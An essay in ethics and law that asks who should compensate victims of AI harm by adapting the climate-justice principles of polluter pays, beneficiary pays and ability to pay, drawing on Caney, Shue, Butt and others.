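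One can still hold that the polluter should pay by treating the state as the polluter. Britain emitted the gas and still exists, and states honour treaties and repay bonds that long-dead ministers signed. But the money comes from living taxpayers, and Caney objects that they had no say in the decisions and might have opposed them. He compares two families, one of which sent a boy to Eton several generations ago, and argues that it would be bizarre to give that boy's descendant a worse education now to even things out.

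In his 2024 article, Caney considers when citizens could be liable for their state's policies. Among other conditions, they must have had a real and equal say, free from manipulation, and the state must have served everyone's interests impartially. Hardly any state met these conditions in 1900, when most women could not vote. The conditions may be too strict, since they would also excuse most citizens from repaying their national debt. His doubts about citizens' liability do not extend to companies. A firm that sold coal in 1920 and still trades can pay for its own actions, without anyone inheriting the debt.

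### People who would not otherwise exist

A stranger objection concerns the victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* counts it among the most challenging problems in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with decisions affecting who will live. The argument runs as follows:

1. Which particular person is born depends on exactly when the parents conceive.
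2. Industrialisation changed who met whom, and when, almost everywhere. After several generations, practically nobody alive would have existed without it.
3. To harm people, in the usual sense, is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. Without industrialisation, a young woman in Vanuatu today would not be better off. She would never have been born.
5. So if her life is worth living, industrialisation has not harmed her, and nobody owes her compensation for it.

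Caney retells an example from Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made the problem famous. We build factories that will release poisonous fumes in 300 years, and building them changes who is alive by then. Parfit thought this policy was plainly bad even though it makes nobody worse off. But that judgment does not establish that anyone has a claim to damages.

The problem also affects arguments about benefit. Caney answers Shue's point about the Belgian child by arguing that she is no better off than she would have been without the Industrial Revolution, because she would not have existed without it. Meyer, in *Why Historical Emissions Should Count*, gives the problem as one of three reasons why compensation for historical emissions is hard to justify. He would still count those emissions when dividing the costs of climate change fairly among people now living.

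One reply is to change the definition of harm. On a threshold view, which Meyer has defended, an action harms people if it leaves them below some decent minimum, whatever their lives would otherwise have been like. The young woman in Vanuatu may then have a claim, but a comfortable homeowner in Miami whose house floods probably does not. Another reply is to treat countries as the victims, since Vanuatu's islands and communities would have existed either way. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks a country's losses matter only because of how they affect individual people. A third reply is that emitters commit a new wrong against people who already exist every year they leave the damage unrepaired, but this works only if they already owed somebody repair.

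The most practical reply to the non-identity problem is that some victims were already alive when the gases were emitted. A man born in Vanuatu in 1980 was alive before the emissions of the 1990s, so they can make him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Counting only emissions since 1990, a cut-off philosophers chose because earlier emitters could plead ignorance, therefore removes much of the problem for adults alive today, but it does little for children born decades after the emissions that affect them.

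### Poor polluters and basic needs

Some countries that pollute heavily are poor, and it seems wrong to make them pay. Caney accepts this but asks us to imagine that such a country suddenly becomes rich for reasons unconnected with its pollution. Most people would then think it should pay for the damage, so poverty seems only to delay the obligation. Shue similarly holds that people without enough for a decent life should bear none of the costs of protecting the climate, even the costs of their own cooperation. He says that asking them to contribute is like asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help repair your leaking roof.

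A family that burns wood to cook dinner is meeting a basic need. It has done nothing wrong, so it owes nothing for those emissions, even if it later becomes rich. Polluters owe only for what they emit beyond their entitlement, and the polluter-pays principle does not define that entitlement. Caney concludes that the principle is incomplete without a wider theory of justice. Neumayer relies on equal shares per person. Caney thinks the poorest should be allowed to emit more than the rich, but does not say how much more. Shue's appeal to "unfair advantage" also depends on knowing what a fair share would be.

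### AI developers are alive and forewarned

In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Every model these companies now sell came out after the statement, so they cannot argue that they were unaware of the risk, as polluters can about emissions from before 1990.

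AI developers have also admitted more specific limits to what they know. In a 2024 letter to California's lawmakers, Anthropic argued against detailed rules in a proposed AI safety law and called AI safety "a nascent field" in which researchers were still working out the best practices. But as Weil points out, if nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, a developer can follow the best existing practice and still cause serious harm. Weil adds that engineers knew users would probably get round the safeguards on their models. Since the Medicare break-in of June 2026, developers can no longer call harm by AI agents abroad hypothetical.

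Signing a general warning about extinction does not show that a developer foresaw a cancer-detection system misdiagnosing patients in poor countries, so each kind of harm needs its own evidence of what the developer knew. If what a developer owes depended on public statements alone, company leaders would soon learn to stop making them. A better test is what the developer could have found out by investigating.

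Butt's test is also much easier to apply to AI, because AI developers knew of a danger, at least in general terms, and carried on. With the mill owners, we have to guess what they would have done if they had known.

The objection that the people responsible are dead also largely disappears, because the AI companies still exist and many of the people who made the decisions still work there. But bankruptcy could leave victims in much the same position as someone trying to collect from a dead mill owner. Weil notes that an accident that killed a million people would leave any developer owing far more than it and its insurers could pay.

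The non-identity problem matters little for the next few years, since most people at risk from today's AI systems have already been born. It would matter for someone born in 2070 who complained about the kind of society AI had produced.

Frontier developers can afford to pay for the harm they cause. Those who can't are more likely to be clinics or small firms that adapt somebody else's model and injure people with it. Shue's minimum would protect such a clinic from having to pay, but it would not help the injured patients.

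The question of entitlement is harder for AI than for the climate. Nobody needs to train a frontier model to eat, but people do build AI to treat diseases and meet other basic needs, and few would say that developers must impose no risk at all. Neumayer could propose dividing a limited resource equally, but there is no comparable stock of permissible AI risk to divide, and it is unclear what an equal share per person of a small chance of catastrophe would mean. Strict liability avoids this problem, but only for harm that has already happened. It needs no quota, because a firm that blasts with dynamite must pay for even the first window it breaks.

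### Risk in place of past harm

Neumayer's sum would be very small for AI. Greenhouse gases have been building up since the Industrial Revolution, whereas frontier models are a few years old and have so far done little harm by comparison. Shue's principle also applies to a party that "has in the past taken an unfair advantage". If the main complaint about AI concerns the future, historical responsibility provides little basis for making those who create the risk pay.

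Two researchers at Lund University, Maria Hedlund and Erik Persson, have gone furthest in adapting the climate principles to this situation. They write about forward-looking responsibility, which Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, define as the obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. In an earlier paper they took five principles that climate ethicists use to divide responsibility, and asked who should guide the development of AI under each of them:

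- Effectiveness gives most responsibility to those who can achieve most, such as big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of powerful countries.
- Equality can mean equal shares of responsibility, which large differences in knowledge and power put out of reach. It can also mean whatever division spreads AI's risks and benefits most evenly.
- Desert, in the climate case, gives more to those who made the mess.
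- Need can spare the people most vulnerable to AI, or it can give them more responsibility so that they gain more influence.
- Ability favours those with knowledge, money and power, and also sets a limit, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

Moral desert was the hardest to transfer to AI, since most of the harm has not happened yet. Persson and Hedlund therefore base it on creating risks or possible benefits instead of on harm already done. On this basis, companies and governments that develop AI have more responsibility than most individuals. The argument for AI compensation lacks a special duty that falls on developers before any harm occurs, and their reasoning seems to supply one.

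But they discuss who should steer AI, and expressly set aside the question of whom to blame or fine when a machine causes harm. Caney similarly distinguishes between who should act and who should pay in climate ethics. For example, a town planner may have a duty to design a low-carbon city without having to pay for it.

Persson and Hedlund argue that a company that could do great good or great harm with AI has more responsibility for guiding it, but the prospect of doing good does not increase what a company owes in damages. They also argue that responsibility has to come with influence, so they are reluctant to exempt vulnerable people from it, because those people could lose their say. Paying damages brings no such influence, so excusing the poor from paying does them no harm. Their more limited idea that creating a risk can give someone a special duty does apply to compensation. Whether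 that duty can include paying for a risk that has not yet harmed anyone is a further question.

### Disputed risks and other people's choices

Weil acknowledges that experts disagree about how large the dangers of AI are and when they might arrive. This is a serious obstacle to charging developers in advance, because nobody can say what a fair charge would be. It is a much smaller obstacle to making them pay for harm when it happens, because a developer that considers the danger negligible should expect such a rule to cost it almost nothing. Weil also argues that liability would slow developers down only when the damage they expected to pay for began to rival the benefits. Neither argument works for a catastrophe too big for the company to pay for, which is the kind of harm experts disagree about most.

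Developers can also point out that other people take part in the harm. The same is true of oil companies, since drivers burn the petrol they sell. But few drivers mean to damage the climate, while someone who uses a model to attack a power grid does mean to cause harm. We normally hold the attacker responsible and not the supplier, which is why the maker of a kitchen knife doesn't normally have to compensate the victim of a stabbing.

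Weil distinguishes AI developers from gun manufacturers because nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build in safeguards that block some kinds of misuse. A supplier that knows how people misuse its product, and could prevent much of that misuse, has a weaker excuse than the knife maker. Anthropic accepted part of this in its 2024 letter, writing that a company should share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else also helped cause it. Weil wants developers to pay even when they followed best practice.

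In 2024 Caney proposed replacing "polluter pays" with "contributor to the problem pays", so that a company that blocked renewable energy would owe something even if it emitted little. By the same reasoning, an AI company that lobbied successfully against a safety rule could share responsibility for an accident involving another company's model. Weil gives the example of a developer that releases a model for anyone to download and modify, which may push competitors to launch their own products too hastily. He thinks no court would hold the first developer liable for what followed. More parties are therefore likely to owe compensation morally than legally, and someone would still have to measure each one's share.

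Victims' choices matter too, since Shue's principle applies to costs that people bear "without their consent". A doctor in Lagos who subscribes to a diagnostic model accepts some risk of error if the maker has been honest about how often it fails. She cannot accept that risk on behalf of a patient who has never heard of the model. Australians whose records sit behind the Medicare portal did not choose to deal with OpenAI's agent, and people who lose power in an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI at all. Consent therefore weakens users' claims over their own use of AI but not the claims of bystanders, who would suffer most of the worst harms that people fear from AI.

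A developer may also argue that poor countries benefit from AI. Shue answered the same argument about industrial technology by noting that poor countries had paid for most of what they received, often by going into debt. This reply is weaker for AI because many people use AI models for free, but giving some people a free service does not compensate others who are harmed.

### "Rivals would build it anyway"

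Developers who fear AI but build it anyway have one more defence, which has no close counterpart in the climate texts. They may argue that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take their place, so their work makes the world safer than it would otherwise be. On this view, someone who reduces a risk should not have to pay for it.

Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident abroad that does $100 billion of harm. If it closed, a careless rival would take over its customers and have a 3 per cent chance of causing the same accident. By staying in business, the careful developer lowers the expected harm from $3 billion a year to $1 billion. Then its system causes the accident anyway.

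The developer may have been right to stay in business, but the people it injured still have $100 billion of losses. A careful blasting company that wins a contract ahead of a reckless one benefits the neighbourhood, but it still pays for the windows it breaks. The defence bears on whether the developer acted wrongly, and hence on blame and punishment, which Shue separated from responsibility for the cost. Caney rejects that separation when people could not have known better, but even he would have less reason to object here, since the developer knew of the danger and could have set money aside.

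Many legal systems protect a doctor who stops to help at a road accident from lawsuits, because otherwise fewer people would help. A developer might reply that it is more like this doctor. But the doctor is unpaid and tries to save the person who might later sue, while a frontier developer sells its services, keeps the profits, and exposes people who never asked for its help. A business that sells rescue services can usually be expected to carry insurance.

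In a weaker version of the defence, the developer claims only that the same harm would have happened without it, not that it is safer than its rivals. A coal exporter could make the same claim about any ship it loads. A rule that accepts this defence can't be right, because if three developers would each be replaced by the other two, all three could truthfully say that stopping would make no difference, and the people they injure would have a claim against nobody.

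The facts behind the stronger version are also hard to establish. The rival has to be more dangerous and on course to build an equally powerful system at about the same time. The developer's own progress must not have sped the rival up, but competitors learn from one another, and Weil worries about races between them. If two developers each call the other more dangerous, at most one is right. Butt asks for near certainty before holding people to a claim about what they would have done in other circumstances. A developer that wants to escape a debt because of what its rivals would have done should have to meet a similar standard, and it is difficult to see how any could.

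The defence is stronger against a charge for risk itself. If developers paid according to how much danger they added, one that had really replaced a more dangerous competitor would have reduced the danger, and would deserve a discount or even a reward. A regulator would then have to estimate what the industry would have looked like without that company.

Paying for harm doesn't require a developer to stop, so the argument that stopping would be dangerous matters only if the payments are so large that customers move to a rival that doesn't have to make them. That could happen if the United States charged its developers and China did not, or the other way round. Weil admits that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Foreign companies would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict rules, but victims might find it hard to collect if a company kept its assets elsewhere.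 He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. A careful developer would then have less reason to fear that paying its victims would lose it customers to a careless rival.

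## Should those who profit from a risky technology pay, even if they did no wrong?

The polluter-pays principle is of little use to victims when the polluter is dead, bankrupt or beyond the reach of any court. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gained from the harmful activity without taking part in it can be made to pay instead. Climate ethicists turned to this idea largely to address what the heirs of past emitters owe. A nurse in Manchester, for example, never ran a cotton mill, but her city has good hospitals and railways partly because other people burned coal there. On this view, she can owe something for that advantage even though she is not to blame for the emissions.

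The beneficiary-pays principle may also cover living emitters who doubt that they do any harm. A driver can argue that one car makes no difference to the climate. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, point out that even if this is true, it is hard to deny that a great many people have benefited from emissions.

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues that the states that have benefited most from the activities behind climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing dangerous warming. He favours a version of this principle modelled on unjust enrichment, the area of law that makes people return gains they have no right to keep, such as money a bank has paid into their account by mistake. But his argument concerns the cost of prevention, so it does not by itself show that a beneficiary owes damages to an islander harmed by flooding.

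Daniel Butt's version is closer to compensation. He argues in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* that someone who benefits involuntarily from another person's wrongdoing can acquire a duty to repair the harm to its victims. In his example, your neighbour leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the gardener cuts your hedge instead. You had meant to order the same job at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. You come home delighted, and your neighbour asks you for the £1,000.

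Butt reports that this example divides audiences sharply. He would pay, because keeping the money takes advantage of a wrong done to her. He argues that it is inconsistent to condemn what the enemy did but refuse to undo it when undoing it would leave you no worse off than if it had never happened.

### Giving up a gain and repairing a loss

A beneficiary could have a duty to give up a tainted gain even if the money did nothing for the victim. Butt does not go that far. He wants beneficiaries to pay only where this helps to repair the loss, and only until the victim no longer suffers from the wrong. What a single beneficiary owes is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

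payment = min(beneficiary's gain, victim's unrepaired loss)

If a firm innocently gained $10 million from a wrong that cost a village $3 million, it owes $3 million. A rule against keeping gains from wrongdoing would take the full $10 million and might send the remaining $7 million to public funds. If the village lost $50 million, the firm owes only the $10 million it gained. Barry and Kirby accept that gains may fall short of losses in this way. Other principles may require somebody else to cover the remaining $40 million, or nobody may have a duty to cover it.

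In *Climate Change as Unjust Enrichment*, Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel (2024) argue that courts should use the doctrine of unjust enrichment against polluters as a supplement to existing law. According to a review of their article in Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, basing claims on profits is attractive because much climate harm lies in the future, whereas the profits exist now and are easier to measure. The same is true of AI, since a developer may earn large profits years before any catastrophe.

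But a claimant must show that the defendant received a benefit, that the benefit was unjust, and that it came at the claimant's expense. The last condition is hard to meet for someone who has so far faced only a risk. The article's examples of unjust gains also include profits from breaking environmental regulations, a very different case from that of the nurse in Manchester. In a paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, Page finds no plausible legal case for recovering gains from climate change, though he thinks there is a strong moral case when the gains come from wrongful enrichment.

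### Benefits nobody could refuse, and benefits since lost

The title of Butt's paper comes from the philosopher David Hume, who went to court when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and charged him for it. Hume objected that if he had to pay, any tradesman could repair any house in Edinburgh and bill the owner. Butt agrees that courts should not enforce such bills. But Hume's contractor chose to do the work in the hope of payment, whereas your neighbour had no choice about paying for your hedge. You also decide whether to keep the benefit, even though you had no say in receiving it.

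That answer works well for cash but less well for a good education, which the nurse cannot hand back. She can only pay money for something she might not have bought at that price. Butt accepts that outsiders can't tell how much a person values a benefit, so he has argued that individuals should work out their own debts. He thinks valuing benefits is much less of a problem for large groups, because a whole nation plainly gains from greater prosperity and longer lives. A democratic community can also decide to accept liability for what its predecessors did.

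Many people who gained from early industry are dead, and Caney objects that it would be unfair to make the living pay for all the benefits that earlier generations enjoyed. Barry and Kirby reply that people need only give up benefits they enjoy themselves. If a family made a fortune from coal and lost it in 1929, the grandchildren owe nothing on this ground. That seems fair to the grandchildren, but it makes the principle unreliable for victims, because a gain can disappear before anyone claims it. English law similarly protects people who spend a mistaken payment in good faith, but not those who knew about the mistake when they spent it.

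Caney points out that a Belgian alive today would not exist without industrialisation, so it did not make her better off than she would otherwise have been. This counts against charging her only if benefiting requires being better off in this way. Barry and Kirby offer a counterexample from South Africa, where some white-owned businesses claimed that they would have done even better without apartheid. But they still made money from apartheid, which seems enough to give them some duty to its victims. Barry and Kirby propose that people also benefit when a process causes them to be in a good state, whatever the alternative would have been, so the Belgian's schooling would count as a benefit of industrialisation.

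This measure solves the problem of her existence but counts too many people as beneficiaries. A farmer in Pakistan who runs a pump on coal-fired electricity has benefited from emissions, even if the 2022 floods destroyed his house. Barry and Kirby allow that people can owe something even if they have not gained overall. That is plausible for a business that profited from apartheid, but not for the farmer.

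### Does benefit alone create a duty?

The philosopher Robert Huseby rejects the beneficiary-pays principle, both for climate change and in general, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015). According to Barry and Kirby, he often agrees that the beneficiary should pay, but for other reasons. The beneficiary may be lucky and the victim unlucky, and many people think the lucky should help the unlucky whether or not the same event affected both.

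Suppose a company's illegal dam floods one village, a natural landslide buries another, and both suffer equally. A farmer downstream gains from the dam because her land no longer floods. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, she owes compensation to the flooded village but not to the buried one. Critics consider this unfair to the buried village, and also to the farmer, because an equally lucky neighbour who inherited good land would pay nothing.

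Barry and Kirby answer with the example of a law firm whose senior members hold women back, so some men win promotions they would not otherwise have won. If these men have a duty to give something up, surely they owe it to the women at that firm, not to unlucky people in general.

The law firm example is persuasive, but perhaps because the men hold the jobs that the women lost. The farmer's dry field was not taken from the village in that way. Neumayer could argue that rich countries took poor countries' share of the atmosphere, so the climate may be closer to the law firm than to the dam. But a debt for using up someone else's share does not depend on benefit alone.

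Other critics doubt that anyone has explained why beneficiaries have a duty to pay. Lindstad (2019) examines three attempts and finds serious problems with each. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that philosophers must find a new explanation or abandon the duty, according to a summary of his work in Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*. He adds that beneficiaries of historical injustice may still have to pay more because they are usually richer than its victims. Fornaroli, in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that the beneficiary-pays principle is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice. If so, much of its appeal comes from the idea that wealth is itself a reason to pay.

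### Must the gain come from a wrong?

Butt's main argument covers only benefits from wrongdoing. He thinks a weaker argument might extend to losses that nobody wrongly caused, such as those due to bad luck or to emitters who did not know the effects of their emissions.

A hotel in Barbados might fill up because a hurricane has closed hotels in Jamaica. Sharing the extra income would be generous, but few people would say the hotel owes it. If arsonists had closed the Jamaican hotels instead, keeping all of it would seem more uncomfortable. The gain and loss are the same in both cases, so the arsonists' wrongdoing seems to matter.

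Barry and Kirby give a case between the two. Villagers upstream catch and store many fish, with no way of knowing the river can run out. Later the village downstream goes hungry. The upstream villagers are not to blame, but they should share their stored fish, and so should any descendants who inherit them. This seems right, although the hunger and the full store would be reasons to share even if the fish had come from another river. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers' connection to the hunger gives them a stronger reason to share than equally well-off strangers would have, and the shared river may explain why.

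For AI, Butt's argument applies to shareholders who did nothing wrong themselves but profited from a developer's recklessness. If the developer was careful and its system still hurt someone, strict liability could make the developer pay, but the argument for charging its shareholders would be much weaker because they would not have profited from a wrong.

### Who gains from AI

| Who gains | How | Why the gain is hard to charge |
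|---|---|---|
| Developers and their shareholders | Profits and rising share prices | The profits may never come, and early investors can sell |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Sales of hardware and computing time | They sell to careful and careless developers alike |
| Host-country treasuries | Taxes on profits, salaries and share sales | Governments spend the money on the public |
| Businesses that adopt AI | Lower costs and new products | Competition may pass the savings on to customers |
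| Ordinary users | Cheap or free help | Each gain is small and hard to price |

Gains from rising share prices can be extremely concentrated. Suppose early investors pay $10 billion for half of a developer, and the stock market later values the whole company at $1 trillion. Their half is then worth $500 billion, a paper gain of $490 billion.

The company's market value is a forecast of its profits, not money it holds, and it does not show who has gained. A pension fund that buys shares at the new price pays in full for those expected profits, so the gain goes to the people who owned the shares before the price rose. If the company later caused a catastrophe and went bankrupt, the fund would lose its investment, while anyone who had already sold would keep the proceeds.

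A developer can already owe compensation because it caused the harm, so its profits matter mainly to whether it can pay. Beneficiary pays could add most to polluter pays when the developer can't. Butt would then seek compensation from those who gained from the wrong. Company law normally protects shareholders from having to pay a company's debts themselves, partly to encourage investment. A moral duty to pay only up to what they gained would be less frightening than unlimited liability, but it would still go further than the law does.

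Not all of a developer's value comes from wrongdoing. Suppose a developer skips safety tests, releases a model three months early and earns an extra $1 billion. The gain from that wrong is $1 billion plus the money it saved on tests. The company would have earned much of the rest of its value even if it had been careful. The amount that innocent beneficiaries owe may therefore be far smaller than the company's market value, and after a large accident it could fall well short of the victims' losses.

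Other gains spread widely. If competition cuts the price of answering a hard science question from 30 cents to 3 cents within a year, a user with 1,000 such questions pays $30 instead of $300.

As prices fall, developers cannot keep charging the old price for the same ability, and a clinic in Lagos can soon afford what only rich firms could buy before. Lower prices do not measure how much users gain, however, because a cheap answer can still be wrong. Taken literally, the beneficiary-pays principle might make a doctor at that clinic help compensate the victims of a cyberattack in Canada. Her gain is small, it probably did not depend on anything the developer did wrong, and collecting her contribution could cost more than it raised. Many poor users would also be exempt from paying under Shue's minimum for a decent life.

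When a bank replaces its call centre staff with AI, its savings include the wages they lose. The gain comes from the loss more directly than in most AI cases. But employers are normally allowed to adopt better technology, so the bank may not have wronged the workers. They may have a claim to help under distributive justice even if the bank owes them no compensation.

### When the victims gain too

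People in exposed countries also used the medicines and machines that industrial growth made possible. If Belgium has to pay because it gained from that growth, it seems consistent to count what Bangladesh gained too. AI developers could make the same argument, since people in exposed countries also use AI, and falling prices would strengthen their case. A country that had gained more from AI than it had lost would then have nothing to claim.

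Suppose a foreign developer's AI brings $130 million in gains to firms and workers in a country's capital, and none to the rest of the country. The developer has neglected an obvious safeguard, and attackers use the model to black out a northern province, whose people lose $30 million. The country's net gain is $100 million. It would be the same if the capital had gained $100 million and nobody had lost anything, or if the capital had gained $1.1 billion and the province had lost $1 billion. Yet the province has a claim for $30 million in the first case, nothing in the second and $1 billion in the third.

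The capital could pay the province $30 million and still be $100 million ahead. Economists sometimes judge a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers, but a policy can pass that test even if the losers are never paid. Passing it also doesn't show that the capital should bear the cost. The capital's firms gained from using AI, not from the missing safeguard or the blackout, so even the beneficiary-pays principle gives them no special duty to compensate the province. If the government still taxes the capital to help the province, it should be able to recover the money from the developer, much as an insurer pays a driver and then recovers the money from whoever hit the car.

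Benefits from AI should not be subtracted from compensation for the harm it causes, even when the same person gains and loses. Suppose a shopkeeper in the province saves $400 a year with AI bookkeeping and loses $300 of frozen food in the blackout, which leaves her $100 ahead. Her case is like that of a passenger who breaks a leg when a supermarket's free shuttle bus crashes. The supermarket cannot deduct years of free rides from what it owes the passenger, because the rides were not payment for the injury and it could have offered them while employing a better driver.

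Under Butt's limit, beneficiaries stop paying once the wrong itself no longer disadvantages the victim. This doesn't support subtracting the shopkeeper's bookkeeping gains from her loss, because building AI was not the wrong in this case. According to Barry and Kirby, Butt measures gains and losses by comparing the actual world with one in which the parties had dealt with each other justly and by consent. In that world the shopkeeper would have had her bookkeeping and no blackout. She would have been $400 ahead instead of $100, so her loss is still $300.

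Some deduction may be right if the developer's carelessness also benefited her. If the missing safeguard would have added $20 a year to her subscription, she would have been $380 ahead with it instead of $400, so her loss is $280 instead of $300. The developer may deduct the $20 she saved, but not the $400 she gained from the product.

This reply is weaker where benefits and harm were inseparable. Nobody in 1850 knew how to industrialise without coal, so it is hard to imagine the same early growth without the emissions. Barry and Kirby suggest that it would be strange for people to complain about harm from a process to which they owe their existence. Yet they also describe a couple who conceive during an infection, which gives their child a painful condition. Had the couple waited, they would have had a different child. Barry and Kirby say that the parents can harm the child even while benefiting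 it. If so, the child could be glad to exist and still have a complaint about the pain.

States also have less reason to count medicine and schools as compensation for the damage from emissions since the 1990s, because by then they had more ways to cut emissions without giving up either.

AI developers would have to show that they could not have provided the same benefits more safely. That will often be difficult, but they may have a stronger case for models that anyone can download and modify. A programmer in Nairobi may depend on being able to modify the model, and the same freedom lets an attacker remove its safeguards. If the attacker then harms that programmer, there is a fair argument for deducting some of the programmer's gains from the compensation. That argument does not apply if the attacker harms a neighbour who has never used the model.

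Gains and losses also vary within a province. Someone probably made money during the blackout by selling generators, while the shopkeeper next door may have lost everything. If the province's account also shows only a net loss, the generator seller's profit reduces the shopkeeper's claim, just as the capital's gains would have done. Compensation should therefore follow individual losses as closely as the records allow, even when a government brings the claim.

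## Should those best able to pay carry the cost?

Under the ability-to-pay principle, the richest parties pay whether or not they caused the harm or gained from it, so they may have no connection with the victim's loss.

Shue defends the ability-to-pay principle by comparing it with a flat rate. In his example, three people have yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and each gives up a third. The poorest pays only $300, a tenth of what the richest pays, but is left with $600 in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750 a year. The richest still has $6,000. Shue prefers rates that rise with resources because a flat rate ignores what people have left.

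Shue's principle applies only to parties who are already "bound to contribute to some common endeavour". It helps those parties divide a cost, but it doesn't establish who has to contribute. Countries that signed the climate convention arguably have a common endeavour. No similar treaty obliges countries to share the cost of AI accidents, so a rich country could accept the principle and still deny owing anything to the victims of one.

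### Harm that no polluter will pay for

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that rich people should pay for the climate harm that making polluters pay leaves uncovered, even if they did not cause it. Some polluters are dead, some could not pay and still live decently, and some climate change is natural. He calls the harm from these sources "the Remainder".

Caney cites an estimate that the sea will rise by almost two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, of which only 70 centimetres will be due to human-caused climate change. To charge polluters, someone would have to work out how much damage those 70 centimetres would do alone, which he thinks is close to impossible. A family whose house is under water needs a new one whatever caused the flooding. Under ability to pay, the people running a fund only have to know what the house costs and who is rich. This advantage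 doesn't extend to preventing harm, since the rich can't prevent it without knowing its causes.

Caney is also less lenient towards ignorant polluters than he was in 2005. He now thinks they should pay if they benefited from their emissions, but no more than they gained, a limit similar to Butt's for innocent beneficiaries. Caney doesn't say who should pay for any damage beyond that, but the wealthy seem the natural candidates, for the same reasons they should cover the Remainder.

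The polluter-pays principle would leave some AI losses uncovered, as it does with climate losses. Attackers may stay anonymous, a developer may go bankrupt, or investigators may be unable to tell which of several models contributed to a blackout. In ordinary cases the uncovered share may be smaller than it is for the climate, because the developers still exist and most have money. In a catastrophe it could be most of the cost.

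### Charging people who did nothing wrong

A taxpayer in Vienna could fairly ask why she should pay for a blackout in Kenya that an American company's model helped to cause. Caney answers that when nobody at fault can pay, somebody innocent must bear the loss, whether that is the rich, the poor or the victims themselves. The rich have the least cause for complaint because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need.

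This reply works only when the company can't pay. If the company has billions, the choice isn't between innocent parties, and the taxpayer can object that the company should pay instead. A pure ability-to-pay rule would still charge her, which is hard to defend. Caney avoids this problem by making polluters pay first.

Caney argues that bystanders should help even then, though some people think they owe nothing. If someone at your table suddenly falls ill and you can help, he says, you should, even though you didn't cause the illness. He also argues that harming people is wrong mainly because it stops them from pursuing their basic interests. If those interests matter that much, they give other people a reason to help as well. These arguments don't show that bystanders owe as much as polluters, and Caney asks less of them. Polluters must pay until they would fall below a decent standard of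 living, whereas bystanders must help only if it isn't too demanding.

Caney would also ask more of people whose wealth has an unjust history. If two people are equally rich but one fortune came from excessive emissions, both owners can argue that taxing them discourages the creation of wealth and restricts their freedom. Only the other owner can add that she acquired her wealth justly, which gives her a stronger objection to paying. Caney applies this reasoning to slavery and other injustices too, but offers no formula for how much more the owners of unjustly acquired wealth should pay. In the case of AI, a fortune made by rushing a model past its safety tests would bear a larger share of the remainder than an equal fortune made by developing AI carefully or selling bicycles.

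Rich people may also object that higher rates weaken the incentive to become rich. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one, and that how much they need is a factual question. AI raises a more serious incentive problem. Suppose two developers are equally rich and only one takes expensive precautions. If wealth alone decides who pays for accidents, the careful developer gets almost no financial return on its precautions. This matters little when the bill is for emissions from 1950, which no charge can prevent, but it matters much more for AI, because developers can still prevent most of the harm that people fear.

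Even if AI makes future generations much richer, their ability to pay may not justify leaving the costs to them. Caney considered the same justification in the case of economic growth and climate change. He answered that prevention now costs less than repair later, and that it is wrong to injure people knowingly and plan to compensate them afterwards.

### Careless people with no money

Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's exemption gives the poor "a license to pollute". A poor household with access to clean heating might still choose coal because it is slightly cheaper, even though it is far dirtier. Other people then suffer the damage, including some who are just as poor. Knight also finds it hard to justify charging people just above a line the full cost when people below it owe nothing.

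Caney told Knight in correspondence that people are entitled to the emissions they need to be able to reach a decent standard of living, and are then responsible for how they use them. A household that could afford clean heating would therefore have to pay for choosing coal. Knight answers that the small extra cost of clean heating might be enough to keep the household from a decent standard of living, in which case it could still burn coal without penalty, however much harm it did.

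Knight would instead balance three aims: raising people's well-being overall, improving the position of the worst off, and rewarding responsible choices. A tax on coal fires could be fair even to poor households, as long as the worst off gained more from a safer climate than they lost in tax. This is more flexible than Caney's exemption, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each aim.

Suppose a start-up with $50,000 in the bank strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable AI model and sells it to fraudsters, who steal $20 million. Under a pure ability-to-pay rule, the start-up would owe almost nothing. But the reason for sparing the poor is to protect people from hardship. A company can't suffer hardship itself, and taking its last $50,000 need not make anybody poor. A charity clinic that misused a model would be different, because its patients might lose their care. Somebody richer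 would have to cover most of the loss in both cases, but a court could still punish the start-up's owners.

### Help, or what victims are owed

Climate-vulnerable states' main objection was that basing payments on ability to pay turns compensation into aid. Suppose emitters cause $100 million of flood damage on an island. If they owe compensation, the island can claim $100 million and spend it as it likes. If rich countries are only giving aid, they may send $10 million, attach conditions, or lend the money.

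Governments may also take the money from an existing aid budget. Developing countries have long feared that money for the environment would replace money for schools and hospitals. Aggarwal and Manimaran (2025) report in *How to Equitably Scale Up Finance for the Loss and Damage Fund* that developed countries often count humanitarian or adaptation money as loss-and-damage finance, which inflates the total.

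Aid usually depends on how poor the recipient is. Antigua and Barbuda is a high-income country by the World Bank's classification, so it has a weak claim to aid after a hurricane, but its income would not affect a claim for compensation. A rich country can also give aid without admitting that it did anything wrong, which helps explain why developed countries insisted that the climate fund was based on cooperation rather than liability.

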